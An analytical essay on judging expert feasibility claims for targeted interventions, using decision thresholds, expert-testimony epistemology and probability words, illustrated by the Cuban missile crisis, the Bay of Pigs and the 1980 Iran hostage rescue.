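# Testing Expert Claims That a Targeted Intervention Is Feasible

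## What a feasibility claim says and how it can be wrong

A feasibility claim is an expert's statement, made with some degree of confidence, that a given action will produce a given effect under given conditions. Military officers make such claims to heads of government, surgeons to patients, and engineers to company directors. Many concern a targeted intervention, an action meant to produce one specific effect while changing little else. Examples include an air strike on a few missile launchers, a raid to free hostages, and a change to an artificial intelligence (AI) model that removes one dangerous ability and keeps the useful ones.

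The person who must decide on such an action can seldom estimate for herself whether it is feasible. Suppose a prime minister's officers propose to free hostages from a house in a foreign city. She does not know how long soldiers need to break through a steel door, or how often captors shoot their captives at the first noise. Only specialists know such things, to the extent that anyone does. She must still order or forbid the raid, and she cannot redo the officers' work first.

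### The parts of a claim

The political philosophers Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, call a state of affairs feasible, roughly, if people could bring it about. Their fuller formula, which the political theorist Stemplowska quotes in *Feasibility* (2016), concerns an agent X who does φ "to bring about O in context Z". This formula contains three parts of a feasibility claim, namely the action, the intended effect and the context. For the raid, φ is a night entry by a team of a certain size, O is that the hostages come out alive, and Z is everything the officers take for granted, such as that the hostages are still in the house and that there are only four guards.

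The remaining part of a feasibility claim is confidence, because it isn't enough to know that success is possible. Stemplowska points out that someone with no medical training could repair a failing heart by extraordinary luck, but nobody would call the operation feasible for that person. She therefore ties feasibility to how likely the agent is to succeed. An officer who says only that the raid "can be done" tells the prime minister almost nothing about that likelihood.

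The likelihood here is the chance of success if the agent tries. A lecturer may be unwilling under any circumstances to dance like a chicken in front of a class, but the dance is still feasible because an attempt would succeed. This definition suits a leader well, because she decides whether anyone tries. It becomes misleading when a plan needs many people to try. Stemplowska imagines everyone on the planet who is able to do so touching their own nose next Tuesday. Nearly everyone would succeed if they all tried, so the definition makes this highly feasible, which is absurd. The same problem arises with a raid that needs a neighbouring state to open its airspace and a bribed guard to leave a gate unlocked. The officers may have assumed this cooperation, when it should be listed among the conditions with its own probability.

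Experts and leaders also fail to distinguish three promises: that the team can carry out the action, that the action will achieve its purpose, and that it will have no serious side effects. Giving a dying man cardiopulmonary resuscitation is different from saving his life, to use Stemplowska's example, and a bystander can do it perfectly without saving him. Soldiers might enter every room on schedule and find that the captors moved the hostages a day earlier. They might bring every hostage home but also kill a family next door, or provoke the same group into murdering captives it holds elsewhere.

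The officers are unlikely to know all three equally well. A commander knows about doors and helicopters, but may know less than a junior diplomat about how the captors' allies will respond. In 1962, President Kennedy received an estimate of how many missiles in Cuba an air strike would destroy, but a leader cannot learn from such an estimate whether the strike would end the danger or start a war.

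### Two ways of being wrong

A leader can make two kinds of error about a feasibility claim. False acceptance is acting on a claim that something can be done when it cannot. False rejection is giving up an action as impossible when it could have been done. False acceptance is easier to see, because a failed raid leaves bodies and an inquiry, while a raid that would have worked but was never launched usually leaves no evidence. Leaders and their advisers who learn only from visible failures will therefore tend to become more cautious, whether or not they should. A leader who demands near certainty before every action will seldom accept a false claim, but she will reject many true ones.

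Claims that a precise action is feasible are especially prone to false acceptance, partly because such actions have so little margin for error. An air force that wants to close an airfield can miss with half its bombs and still succeed. Soldiers rescuing hostages from a dark room must use enough force to stop the guards but not so much that they kill the hostages. A precise action also needs many things to go right at once. The rescuers must have the right location, surprise the guards, get inside, and tell captives from captors. And a targeted intervention must, by definition, spare its surroundings, so damage that a cruder plan could accept counts as failure.

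These events are often not independent, meaning that learning that one has happened changes the probability of the others. For example, if someone has warned the captors, they won't be surprised, they will have more guards, and the hostages will probably be gone.

Planners tend to miss such things. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) lists over-optimism and the failure to consider contingencies and "pathways to failure" as hazards of planning. It also cites the Chilcot Inquiry's criticism of the "misleading and unjustified certainty" in the intelligence on Iraq's weapons. Such certainty is a fault in the confidence part of a claim, and it can do harm even when the experts have described the action and its conditions carefully.

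### How likely is likely enough

Confidence is easiest to examine as a number. Probability here means a degree of belief, or how strongly a person expects something, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even a raid that will happen only once can therefore have a probability, though some estimates are still better than others. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated officer gives each of many operations an 80 per cent chance of success, about eight in ten succeed.

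How high must the number be? Give the option of not acting a value of zero. Let success gain B compared with not acting, let failure lose L, and let p be the probability of success. The expected value of acting is the gain weighted by its probability minus the loss weighted by its own:

pB − (1 − p)L

Acting is better than not acting when this is greater than zero, that is, when pB > L − pL. Moving the terms in p to one side gives p(B + L) > L, and so

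p > L / (L + B).

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability of success at which acting and not acting are equally good. Above it, acting is better. Suppose that freeing the hostages is worth 100 and a failed raid is worth −200. The threshold is 200/300, or two thirds. At a 90 per cent chance of success, the raid's expected value is 90 − 20 = 70. At 60 per cent, it is 60 − 80 = −20, so the prime minister should refuse the raid even though it is more likely to succeed than fail.

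The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. If the loss from failure equals the gain from success, the threshold is one half. If the loss is a quarter of the gain, the threshold is one fifth, and the prime minister should approve a raid with a better than one-in-five chance of success, even if it will probably fail. Stemplowska assumes for convenience that an action needs at least a 50 per cent chance to count as feasible, and leaves open whether the figure should be higher or lower. Someone deciding whether to act can't rely on a single figure, because the right one changes with the ratio of loss to gain.

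The same reasoning is familiar in medicine, where a doctor must often decide whether to treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the classic formula for the threshold probability of disease as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. Multiplying top and bottom by H gives H/(H + B), the same expression with H in place of L.

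Two of their warnings apply here too. The threshold depends on the decision-maker's values. If the prime minister gives the losses from a failed raid twice the weight that her officers do, L becomes 400 and her threshold rises from two thirds to four fifths. The officers can tell her the probability of success, but they have no special authority on how much a failure would matter.

The other warning is against counting the same thing twice. The formula works only if the probability and the values are independent, and Djulbegovic and colleagues show how easily doctors break this rule when they define a disease by the outcome the treatment is supposed to prevent. A leader planning a raid can make a similar mistake. If "success" means that the hostages get out and no bystander dies, then a raid that kills a bystander is a failure, and L must include those deaths. If "success" means only that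 the hostages get out, bystanders may die in a successful raid, and B has to be smaller. Either definition is sound, but a leader who takes the probability from one and the values from the other will get a meaningless answer.

B and L measure differences from not acting, and not acting is rarely harmless. If the captors will probably kill the hostages anyway, a successful rescue gains more and a failed one loses less. With B at 150 and L at 100, the threshold drops to 40 per cent.

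The distinction between carrying out an action and achieving its purpose can change the decision. Suppose the officers put the chance of reaching the hostages at 90 per cent, and the chance that the hostages then survive at 70 per cent. The probability of success is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent. That is below the two thirds needed to approve the raid, but a prime minister who heard only the 90 per cent figure would have approved it.

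A leader may also be able to find out more before deciding. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds that separate cases where a doctor should test first from cases where it is better to treat or withhold treatment immediately. These thresholds depend on the value of information, meaning how much testing first is likely to improve the decision.

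### What a novice can go on

The value of p in this arithmetic comes from the experts, and the prime minister still has to decide how far to believe them. The philosopher John Hardwig held that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks this too pessimistic. A novice usually lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion, but may have reasons of her own for thinking that the expert's reasons are good. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use when two experts disagree: the arguments each side gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

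Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice because many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that she cannot check whether they are true. But if one expert answers every point and the other repeatedly has no answer, that is some evidence that the first knows more, even if she cannot judge the answers. This evidence is fallible, since a practised debater or a well-coached witness can give the same impression.

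A prime minister often has no second expert to compare with her officers unless she appoints one, because the officers present a single plan and all support it. This is one reason to have a red team, a group separate from the planners that looks for faults in the plan. The UK Ministry of Defence defines a red team as a team formed to subject an organisation's plans and assumptions to "rigorous analysis and challenge".

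Whether agreement among experts is much better evidence than a lively debate depends on how the experts came to agree. Goldman considers a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Even a thousand such followers add no evidence beyond the guru's word, just as repeating a rumour doesn't make it more credible.

He proves the point with Bayes's rule, the standard method for revising a degree of belief in the light of evidence. Let H be the hypothesis that the raid would work, and let X and Y be two officers who both endorse it. The strength of their joint endorsement as evidence is the product of two ratios:

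[P(X endorses | H) / P(X endorses | not H)] × [P(Y endorses | X endorses, H) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, not H)]

The upright bar means "given that". The left-hand ratio measures how much evidence X's statement provides, and the right-hand ratio measures how much Y's statement adds once X has spoken. If Y always follows X, both terms of the right-hand ratio equal 1, so Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if Y agrees with X 80 per cent of the time whether or not the raid would work, because the ratio is then 0.8/0.8 = 1.

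In an invented example, the prime minister initially thinks a raid is 50 per cent likely to be workable. X endorses 80 per cent of workable raids and 40 per cent of unworkable ones, so X's endorsement doubles the odds and raises her estimate to two thirds, exactly her threshold. If Y is equally reliable and reached the same view independently, the odds double again and her estimate rises to 80 per cent. If Y and ten colleagues agree only because they read X's report, her estimate stays at two thirds.

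She therefore needs some reason to think that Y would have noticed if X were wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y may have reached the conclusion independently of X, as when two laboratories run separate experiments. Or Y may have started from X's reasoning, looked hard for objections that X had not considered, and found that none of them held. If officers all rely on one informant's sketch of the house, their agreement about its layout fits neither case, however many or senior they are.

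Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that simply counting experts is often a bad idea, but denies that agreement without independence is always worthless, and holds that the formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Some doubt is reasonable, because if Y chose carefully whom to follow, that choice is some evidence that X is reliable. Y's agreement with X then deserves slightly more than zero weight, but twelve signatures on one report still count for far less than twelve separate opinions.

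Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement too, since established experts award them to people who have mastered the methods and beliefs those experts consider basic. Credentials help distinguish an officer from an impostor, but they help much less in choosing between two officers who trained at the same staff college.

Interests are easier for an outsider to see. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole profession is harder to detect, because the other experts a novice consults have it too. A research community that competes for money may habitually overstate its evidence to outsiders, and a military unit that exists to carry out raids has a similar interest in the belief that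 raids work.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that she can judge some past answers even in a field she does not understand, because a statement that only experts can assess at one time may be one that anyone can check later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see. If a forecaster is repeatedly right about such things, a novice can infer that the forecaster knows something, without learning what it is.

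*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more sceptical that judging the experts rather than the issue reliably gives a novice a better justified opinion. Goldman himself claims only a mixed result, and concedes that a juror, for instance, cannot look up the witnesses' track records. The prime minister is better placed, since she can order her staff to check how the officers' earlier forecasts turned out. But targeted interventions are often rare, and some have never happened before, so the record may be short or concern operations that only loosely resemble this one.

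## Stating exactly what the experts promise

A leader can learn from an expert's track record only if the expert's earlier statements were definite enough to turn out wrong, and the claim she is now considering must be definite too. When she tries to write down what would make it false, she may find that her advisers have promised less than she thought, or that two of them have promised different things. President John F. Kennedy met both problems within two years, in one case because of a percentage and in the other because of an adjective.

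### Ninety per cent of what?

On 14 October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet crews installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. By Sunday 21 October Kennedy had more or less settled on a naval blockade, but a quick air strike had tempted him from the start. That morning he discussed the strike again with Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and General Walter Sweeney, whose aircraft would fly the mission. Teaching American History publishes McNamara's record of the meeting as *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962).

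Sweeney was certain that the strike would be "successful". He also thought that even in the best conditions it would probably leave some of the known missiles intact, so he must have counted a strike as successful even if it didn't destroy them all. Taylor gave a figure: "The best we can offer you is to destroy 90% of the known missiles."

Taylor's offer of nine tenths applied only to the known missiles. McNamara assumed that there were about 48 missiles on the island, of which the Americans had located about 30. Nine tenths of 30 is 27, which is 56 per cent of 48. A strike that fully lived up to Taylor's offer would have left 21 missiles, 3 that the aircraft had failed to destroy and 18 that nobody had found.

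Even the 48 was uncertain, because it was based on the number of trips that one Soviet ship seemed to have made. The Americans had also seen equipment for about 40 launchers, which would normally have come with 80 missiles, and 27 is only a third of 80. Counting launchers gives another answer. Analysts thought that 32 of the 40 were at known sites with enough equipment to be worth attacking. Nine tenths of 32 is about 29, or 72 per cent of the 40. Counting launchers makes some sense, since a missile is useless without one, but Taylor had been talking about missiles.

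John McCone, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), joined the meeting late and wrote his own account of it. *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense* (McCone, 1962) says that McNamara and Taylor told the president they could not be absolutely sure a strike would destroy all the missiles, and "indicated a 90 per cent probability". This most naturally means a 90 per cent probability of destroying every missile, which is a far stronger promise than destroying 90 per cent of them.

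Half an hour after the meeting, Taylor briefed the other Joint Chiefs. In the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*, Taylor asks about the chances of "getting the known targets", and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, replies "90 percent". LeMay could have meant the chance of getting each target or the chance of getting all of them. An official made these notes by hand in 1976 and may have shortened what the two men said.

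The readings are far apart. Suppose that each of the 30 known missiles has a 0.9 chance of destruction, independently of the others. The strike then destroys 27 on average, but the chance that it destroys all 30 is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04,

or about 4 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 30, the Air Force would have needed a chance of about 99.65 per cent against each missile.

The assumption of independence is convenient but probably false, because cloud or a leaked plan would have affected many sites at once. Without it, an average of 27 missiles destroyed is compatible with almost any chance of complete success up to 90 per cent. If the strike always destroyed exactly 27 missiles, the chance of destroying all 30 would be zero. If it destroyed all 30 nine times in ten and none the tenth time, the average would still be 27, but the chance of complete success would be 90 per cent. McNamara's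 version and McCone's agree only in the second case, which is an unusual one. A leader who hears an expected share therefore has to ask separately for the chance of complete success.

McNamara's later memory of the conversation supports the weaker promise. In Time's *Oct. 27, 1962*, he recalls Sweeney telling Kennedy that the aircraft would destroy the great majority but that "there might be one or two or five left". If the aircraft had an independent 0.9 chance of destroying each of 30 missiles, the probability that between one and five would be left is about 88 per cent. McNamara thought that no president would knowingly run that risk.

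Whether a few surviving missiles mattered depended on the purpose of the strike. Destroying 27 missiles would have been a considerable gain if Kennedy wanted to weaken a future Soviet attack, but a single survivor could mean failure if he wanted to be sure that no missile from Cuba would hit an American city in retaliation. The CIA believed 8 to 12 missiles were already operational and could fire on two and a half to four hours' notice, including a final countdown of 20 to 40 minutes. The first wave of aircraft would give 10 minutes' warning and the second 40 minutes, so a crew that had already begun its countdown might launch before the second wave arrived.

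Taylor, Sweeney and McNamara also told the president that more strikes must follow on later days, and that these would "lead inevitably to an invasion". This changes the proposed action as well as its effect. They were in effect offering something few people would call a targeted intervention. About 350 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft) would destroy at best 27 of the 30 missiles already located. Perhaps 18 more would remain somewhere on the island, a few might be fired, and the United States would then have to invade Cuba.

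### The strike that Kennedy's advisers wanted

The political scientist Graham Allison made the opposite complaint, that the generals had promised too little. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), he wrote "That fact was false" about Sweeney's assertion that the Air Force could guarantee no more than 90 per cent effectiveness in a "surgical" strike.

Allison argued that the politicians and the Air Force used "air strike" to mean different things. Kennedy's advisers wanted a narrow attack on the missiles. The Air Force, which had long wanted to be rid of Castro, meant the kind of operation it already had plans for, with heavy bombing of missile sites, storage depots, airports and the artillery facing the American base at Guantánamo. The advisers couldn't understand why the job needed as many as 500 sorties. By Allison's account, no Air Force estimator examined the narrow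 strike in detail during the first week of the crisis. The estimators ruled it out, reasoning that the missiles were "mobile" and that only extensive bombing would be sure to hit them.

In the second week, civilian experts asked what "mobile" meant. They found that crews could move and reassemble the missiles in six days. The missiles, Allison wrote, were "mobile in the sense that small houses are mobile". Officials reclassified them as "movable", and planners worked out a surgical strike, which became one of the options for the end of that week. If this account is right, the president had lost an option he wanted because "mobile" was used loosely.

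Allison and Zelikow (1999) changed much of the story when they rewrote *Essence of Decision* using Kennedy's tape recordings and Soviet files. They dropped the flat statement that the 90 per cent limit was false. They describe planning that began in August 1962, when Kennedy asked for a study of options that included a pinpoint attack. Sweeney's staff built a copy of the concrete aircraft shelters in Cuba and practised bombing it in Nevada. Much of this work concerned aircraft, because nobody had yet seen the missiles, but it is still hard to argue that the Air Force made its estimates without careful study.

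According to the new account, planners used the results of practice runs to work out how many aircraft to send, and they defined success as a 90 per cent chance of destroying the targets. Kennedy wanted to know how well the strike would work, but the 90 per cent figure he was given partly reflected the standard the planners had chosen when they designed it.

A president who knew this could have asked what it would take to do better. The plan sent six aircraft against each launcher. If six aircraft attacking independently have a 90 per cent chance of destroying a launcher, twelve have a 99 per cent chance, because the chance that all twelve fail is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Against 30 such targets, the chance of destroying every one would rise from 4 per cent to 0.99³⁰, or about 74 per cent. Real attacks are less independent, and the planners found that going much above 90 per cent took a disproportionate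 number of aircraft. Adding aircraft also would not have helped against missiles that the Americans had not found.

Allison and Zelikow also revised the point about mobility. Moving the missiles would have taken perhaps 48 hours instead of six days, and the Americans could have tracked such large loads on the roads. That was still too slow to escape a surprise attack, and possibly too slow to escape one with 24 hours' notice. Taylor described the latter option to the Chiefs, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 20*. This part of Allison's criticism still holds, although even slow missiles could have disappeared between the first strike and those on later days.

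The military was not alone in pushing for a large operation. The University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* records that the Chiefs agreed that day that they would rather do nothing than attack only the medium-range missiles. On 21 October Taylor told the Chiefs that Sweeney wanted 150 more planes to get the missiles and 500 for "the whole job", and that the president had said any strike would do the whole job. By 25 October McNamara was telling Kennedy that they would soon have "a fair chance of destroying them with very few aircraft". It isn't clear whether McNamara thought a "fair chance" was better or worse than 90 per cent.

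### What was in Cuba

Soviet evidence now makes it possible to check some of the conditions behind the estimate. *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Norris 2012) counts 42 medium-range missiles in Cuba, 6 of them for training, with 24 launchers and 36 warheads. The Soviet Union also planned to send longer-range missiles, with another 16 launchers, but these never arrived. The American assumption of 48 missiles was therefore a little high. Destroying 27 would have removed 64 per cent of the 42 or, if none of the 27 was a training missile, 75 per cent of the 36 meant for use.

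The missiles were also less ready than the CIA believed. On 22 October, the first day Kennedy might have ordered the strike, no crew had fuelled a missile, aimed it or fitted its warhead. Only six to eight launchers were operational when the order to dismantle them came on 28 October. If the US had attacked on the 22nd, probably no missile could have fired immediately. It is harder to say whether the attack would have destroyed the warheads, because Norris places them in vans near the missile sites in one passage and in a separate store at Bejucal in another.

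All this makes the strike look better than it did to Kennedy, but the invasion that his generals expected to follow looks much worse, because the Soviet force in Cuba also had smaller nuclear weapons. By 22 October it had 54 warheads for short-range cruise missiles, battlefield rockets and bombers, and another 44 arrived the next day. American officials knew nothing of these weapons, and they estimated the number of Soviet troops at about a quarter of the actual figure, which was nearly 42,000. Historians disagree about whether the Soviet commander ever had permission to use the smaller weapons on his own authority, but he probably could have used them anyway, because Moscow seems to have had no technical means of stopping him.

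Kennedy was right to reject the claim that an air strike would remove all the missiles without a nuclear reply or an invasion. Nobody could honestly promise that while 18 of the assumed missiles had not been found, and what historians have learned since makes such a promise look more reckless. A weaker claim, that a small surprise attack could destroy most of the known missiles, was probably true, and Allison had reason to complain that officers had dismissed it too easily. But Kennedy needed more than that from a strike. He never quite gave up the option, and Taylor told the Chiefs on the evening of 21 October that there would be no air strike, "but it is in the offing". Kennedy also had an alternative, since the blockade and a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey got the Soviet missiles out. A successful strike would therefore have gained less than a comparison with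 doing nothing suggests, though this doesn't prove that the blockade was safe.

### A "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

Kennedy had already had a bad experience with an imprecise estimate. When he took office in January 1961, he inherited a CIA plan to land a small force of Cuban exiles near Trinidad, on Cuba's south coast, to begin the overthrow of Fidel Castro. The Joint Chiefs sent McNamara their evaluation of the plan on 3 February, best known for the phrase "a fair chance of ultimate success" (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*).

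It is hard to tell what "ultimate success" meant. The exiles were to land, hold a beachhead long enough to set up a provisional government and inspire uprisings across Cuba, and join guerrillas in the mountains if the Cuban army drove them out. In the body of the evaluation, the Chiefs judged that the force should manage the landing and the guerrilla fighting, and gave the "fair chance" only to the beachhead and the uprisings. In the summary, they applied the same words to the whole plan and added that even if it fell short, it could contribute to Castro's eventual overthrow, a claim that would be hard to disprove whatever the result.

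The Chiefs expected the air attacks to succeed if they achieved surprise and if the CIA was right about Cuba's air defences. They judged the supply arrangements adequate for an unopposed landing but expected them to fail against "moderate, determined resistance". The ground force had 826 men, 18 of them assigned to supplies, and the Cuban army had 32,000. The Chiefs wrote that, without a popular uprising or "substantial follow-on forces", that army could eventually destroy the beachhead. They did not say whose forces these would be, and they listed the degree of popular support among the unknown factors. Their "fair chance" was therefore largely a forecast of how Cuban civilians would behave, a subject outside their expertise, which was in landings and air attacks.

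The Chiefs acknowledged that they had assessed the exiles' fighting ability from "second and third hand reports", mostly a briefing on 31 January. They found no sign that anyone had formally tested the force's readiness for combat. The men had received no training in amphibious landings, and nobody had scheduled any. The Chiefs therefore asked for an independent evaluation by a team of Army, Navy and Air Force officers, and the CIA agreed on 8 February.

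Three officers visited the exiles' base in Guatemala at the end of that month. According to the official inquiry into the invasion, which Taylor led in the spring of 1961, they put the odds against achieving surprise at 85 to 15. The Air Force officer warned that without surprise the attack would fail, because a single Cuban aircraft with machine guns could sink most of the invasion fleet.

If surprise has a 15 per cent chance and the attack fails without it, the plan's chance of success cannot be above 15 per cent, even if everything else goes perfectly. (The next section covers multiplying the chances of steps.) Yet when the Chiefs reported to McNamara on 10 March, they still expected the force to achieve initial success. In February they had written "if surprise is achieved". By March they had an estimate of how likely surprise was, but they did not change their conclusion.

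Kennedy thought a landing at Trinidad too conspicuous, so the CIA moved it west to the Bay of Pigs. The Chiefs preferred this site to the other alternatives but considered it less likely to succeed than Trinidad. Swamps surrounded the new beaches, and the mountains where the exiles were to shelter after a defeat were now some 80 miles away. The favourable February evaluation was of the Trinidad landing, which had a practical escape route.

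The exiles landed on 17 April. Earlier air attacks had failed to destroy all of Castro's aircraft, and Kennedy had cancelled a further attack planned for that morning. The surviving planes, including armed jet trainers, sank one supply ship and crippled another. In February the Chiefs had warned that the air strikes could fail if Cuba had jets. There was no general uprising, and the fighting was over in three days. More than a hundred of the exiles and four American airmen died. Cuba captured nearly 1,200 men and held most of them until December 1962, when it released them in return for about $53 million in food and medicine.

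The February evaluation contains no percentage. The claim that "fair" meant about 30 per cent comes from the journalist Peter Wyden's history *Bay of Pigs* (1979), which drew on an interview with David Gray, the general who had briefed the Chiefs on the plan. Gray recalled that his group had put the odds at about 30 to 70. *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Gardner's book on forecasting skill, gives the odds as three to one against, or 25 per cent. These figures are recollections from long after the outcome was known, so they are weak evidence of the exact estimate. But an officer who thinks a plan will probably fail can naturally call its chances "fair", and a president can take that as encouragement.

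The threshold for acting depends heavily on the probability of success, p. Acting is worthwhile when the ratio of gain to loss, B/L, is greater than (1 − p)/p. At 30 per cent, the gain from success must be at least 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 times, the loss from failure. At 60 per cent, which is a plausible reading of "fair", it need only be two thirds of the loss. At 15 per cent, the ceiling implied by the officers who went to Guatemala, it must be more than five and a half times the loss. Kennedy might have approved the landing at any of these probabilities, but the risk he accepted would have been very different.

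### Words and numbers

The CIA had run into this problem with its own estimates ten years earlier. In 1951 its analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who helped to run the office that produced the estimate, what the phrase meant. Kent said he personally put the chance of an attack at about 65%. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean a much lower chance. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him what chance they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

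In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent proposed tying a few phrases to ranges of numbers:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6% |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5% |

On this scale, "a fair chance", as Gray remembered its meaning, is "probably not". Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the poets, resisted his proposal because they thought numbers were a poor way to express a judgement. American intelligence eventually adopted a similar scale. A 2015 directive gives seven ranges, and "likely", for example, means 55 to 80 per cent.

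Fixed phrases prevent misunderstandings like the one over Yugoslavia, but they still discard information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters, using 888,328 numerical probability forecasts from a tournament on world politics. They rounded the forecasts to the coarser values that common verbal expressions would allow, then compared the accuracy of the rounded and original forecasts.

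One standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score. In its simplest form it is (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If events of a certain kind really happen with frequency p, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The left term is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. The right term is the penalty for stating f when the truth is p. Rounding makes scores worse on average if the original numbers were closer to the truth than the rounded ones. If the extra detail was only noise, rounding should do little harm and might help.

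Friedman and colleagues found that rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, even with the categories recommended to intelligence analysts, so replacing the numbers with words would have lost some useful information. The result did not depend on extreme forecasts, short time horizons or a particular scoring rule.

Small losses of accuracy can matter a lot near an action threshold. The prime minister in the hostage example has a threshold of two thirds, so she should refuse the raid at 60 per cent and approve it at 78 per cent, but both count as "likely" under the 2015 directive. She cannot decide from that word, even though the officer who chose it may have known enough to settle the matter.

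Numerical estimates can give false precision, as people who dislike them usually object. An officer who puts a raid's chances at 63 per cent cannot tell 63 from 61, and the digits may make a guess look like a measurement. Giving a range and the reasons for it is a better solution than using vague words, which leave the officer just as unsure and make it harder for anyone else to see how unsure he is. The Chiefs could have written in February 1961 that the plan had about a 30 per cent chance of success, that the estimate rested on second-hand reports, and that a visit to Guatemala might raise or lower it considerably. That would have told Kennedy more about their uncertainty than "fair" did.

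The tournament is imperfect evidence for raids and landings, because its questions had clear answers within a fairly short time and the forecasters could see how they were doing and improve. An officer estimating the chances of a unique operation has no such practice. Experiments with national security professionals also give the sceptics some support. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) found that decision-makers who received numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. But when participants had to produce the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those with the worst judgement. A leader therefore has good reason to ask for numbers, but she should not assume that an officer who answers "90 per cent" without hesitation knows more than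 one who offers a range.

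## Breaking a plan into steps and combining their chances

A single figure for a whole plan gives an outsider little to question. If an officer puts a raid's chances at 80 per cent, the prime minister cannot tell which part of the plan worries him. She will learn more by asking what has to happen, in what order, and how likely each step is if all the earlier ones have succeeded. She can then check the combined figure herself by multiplying those probabilities.

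In April 1980 the United States tried to rescue 53 Americans whom armed Iranians were holding hostage after seizing the embassy in Tehran. The plan, as the Department of Defense's *Failed Iran Hostage Rescue Continues to Teach Lessons 45 Years Later* (2025) describes it, would have taken two nights. It had roughly seven steps:

1. Eight helicopters from an aircraft carrier and six transport planes reach Desert One, a refuelling site in the Iranian desert, with enough helicopters in working order.
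2. The helicopters refuel, take on the assault team and leave before anyone raises the alarm.
3. They drop the team in the mountains 65 miles from Tehran, and everyone stays hidden through the next day.
4. Agents drive the team to the embassy that night.
5. The team storms the embassy and brings the hostages out alive.
6. The helicopters collect everyone from the embassy compound or a nearby football stadium.
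7. Army Rangers hold an airfield 35 miles to the south while transport planes fly everyone out.

Each entry is something the plan could not do without, and something that anyone could later say had or had not happened. The list includes the work of people outside the force, such as the agents. The probability that all seven steps succeed is

P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(7 | 1 to 6).

Every factor after the first is a conditional probability. An officer estimating the chance that step 5 succeeds should therefore assume the team has already reached the embassy unseen.

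If each of the seven factors is 0.95, the product is 0.95⁷, or about 0.70. If each is 0.90, it is about 0.48. These figures are illustrative, since nobody published such estimates for the real plan, but they show that small differences in each factor can change the decision. A prime minister who requires a two-thirds chance of success should approve the raid in the first case and refuse it in the second. An officer who claims 90 per cent for the whole plan is implying an average of about 98.5 per cent for each step.

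Experts seldom do this multiplication in their heads. Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin (2022), in *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome Based on a Sequence of Events*, surveyed 215 doctors about outcomes that depended on two steps. Obstetricians, for example, estimated how likely a badly positioned baby was to turn, how likely a normal delivery was once it had turned, and how likely both were to happen. In all, 78 per cent of the doctors gave the whole sequence a probability at least as high as one of its uncertain steps, which is impossible unless the other step is certain. Their estimates for the sequence were on average 13 to 20 percentage points above the product of their estimates for the steps. Asking about the steps first made no significant difference, and only one doctor gave the exact product.

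More experience with the individual steps may not stop people from overestimating the chance that all of them will succeed. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) gave participants more practice with the separate events, but the participants still overestimated the chance of the events occurring together. Memory aids for the separate probabilities reduced the error. A leader should therefore have the estimates written down and get someone to multiply them, instead of asking the expert for an overall estimate.

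### Six helicopters out of eight

The first step contains a calculation of its own, because the plan did not need every helicopter to arrive. The commander had decided that at least six working helicopters must reach Desert One. Suppose that each of the eight has the same chance p of doing so, and that the failures are independent. Six or more arrive if none fails, if exactly one fails (which can happen in 8 ways) or if exactly two fail (28 ways), so the probability is

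p⁸ + 8p⁷(1 − p) + 28p⁶(1 − p)².

If p is 0.9, the chance that at least six of the eight helicopters remain usable is 0.43 + 0.38 + 0.15, or 0.96. If p is 0.75, it is only 0.68. If ten helicopters set out and the force still needs six, the chances rise to 0.998 and 0.92. These values of p are again illustrations. With eight helicopters, lowering p from 0.9 to 0.75 makes a shortage about eight times as likely, so anyone judging the plan needed to know where its reliability figure came from.

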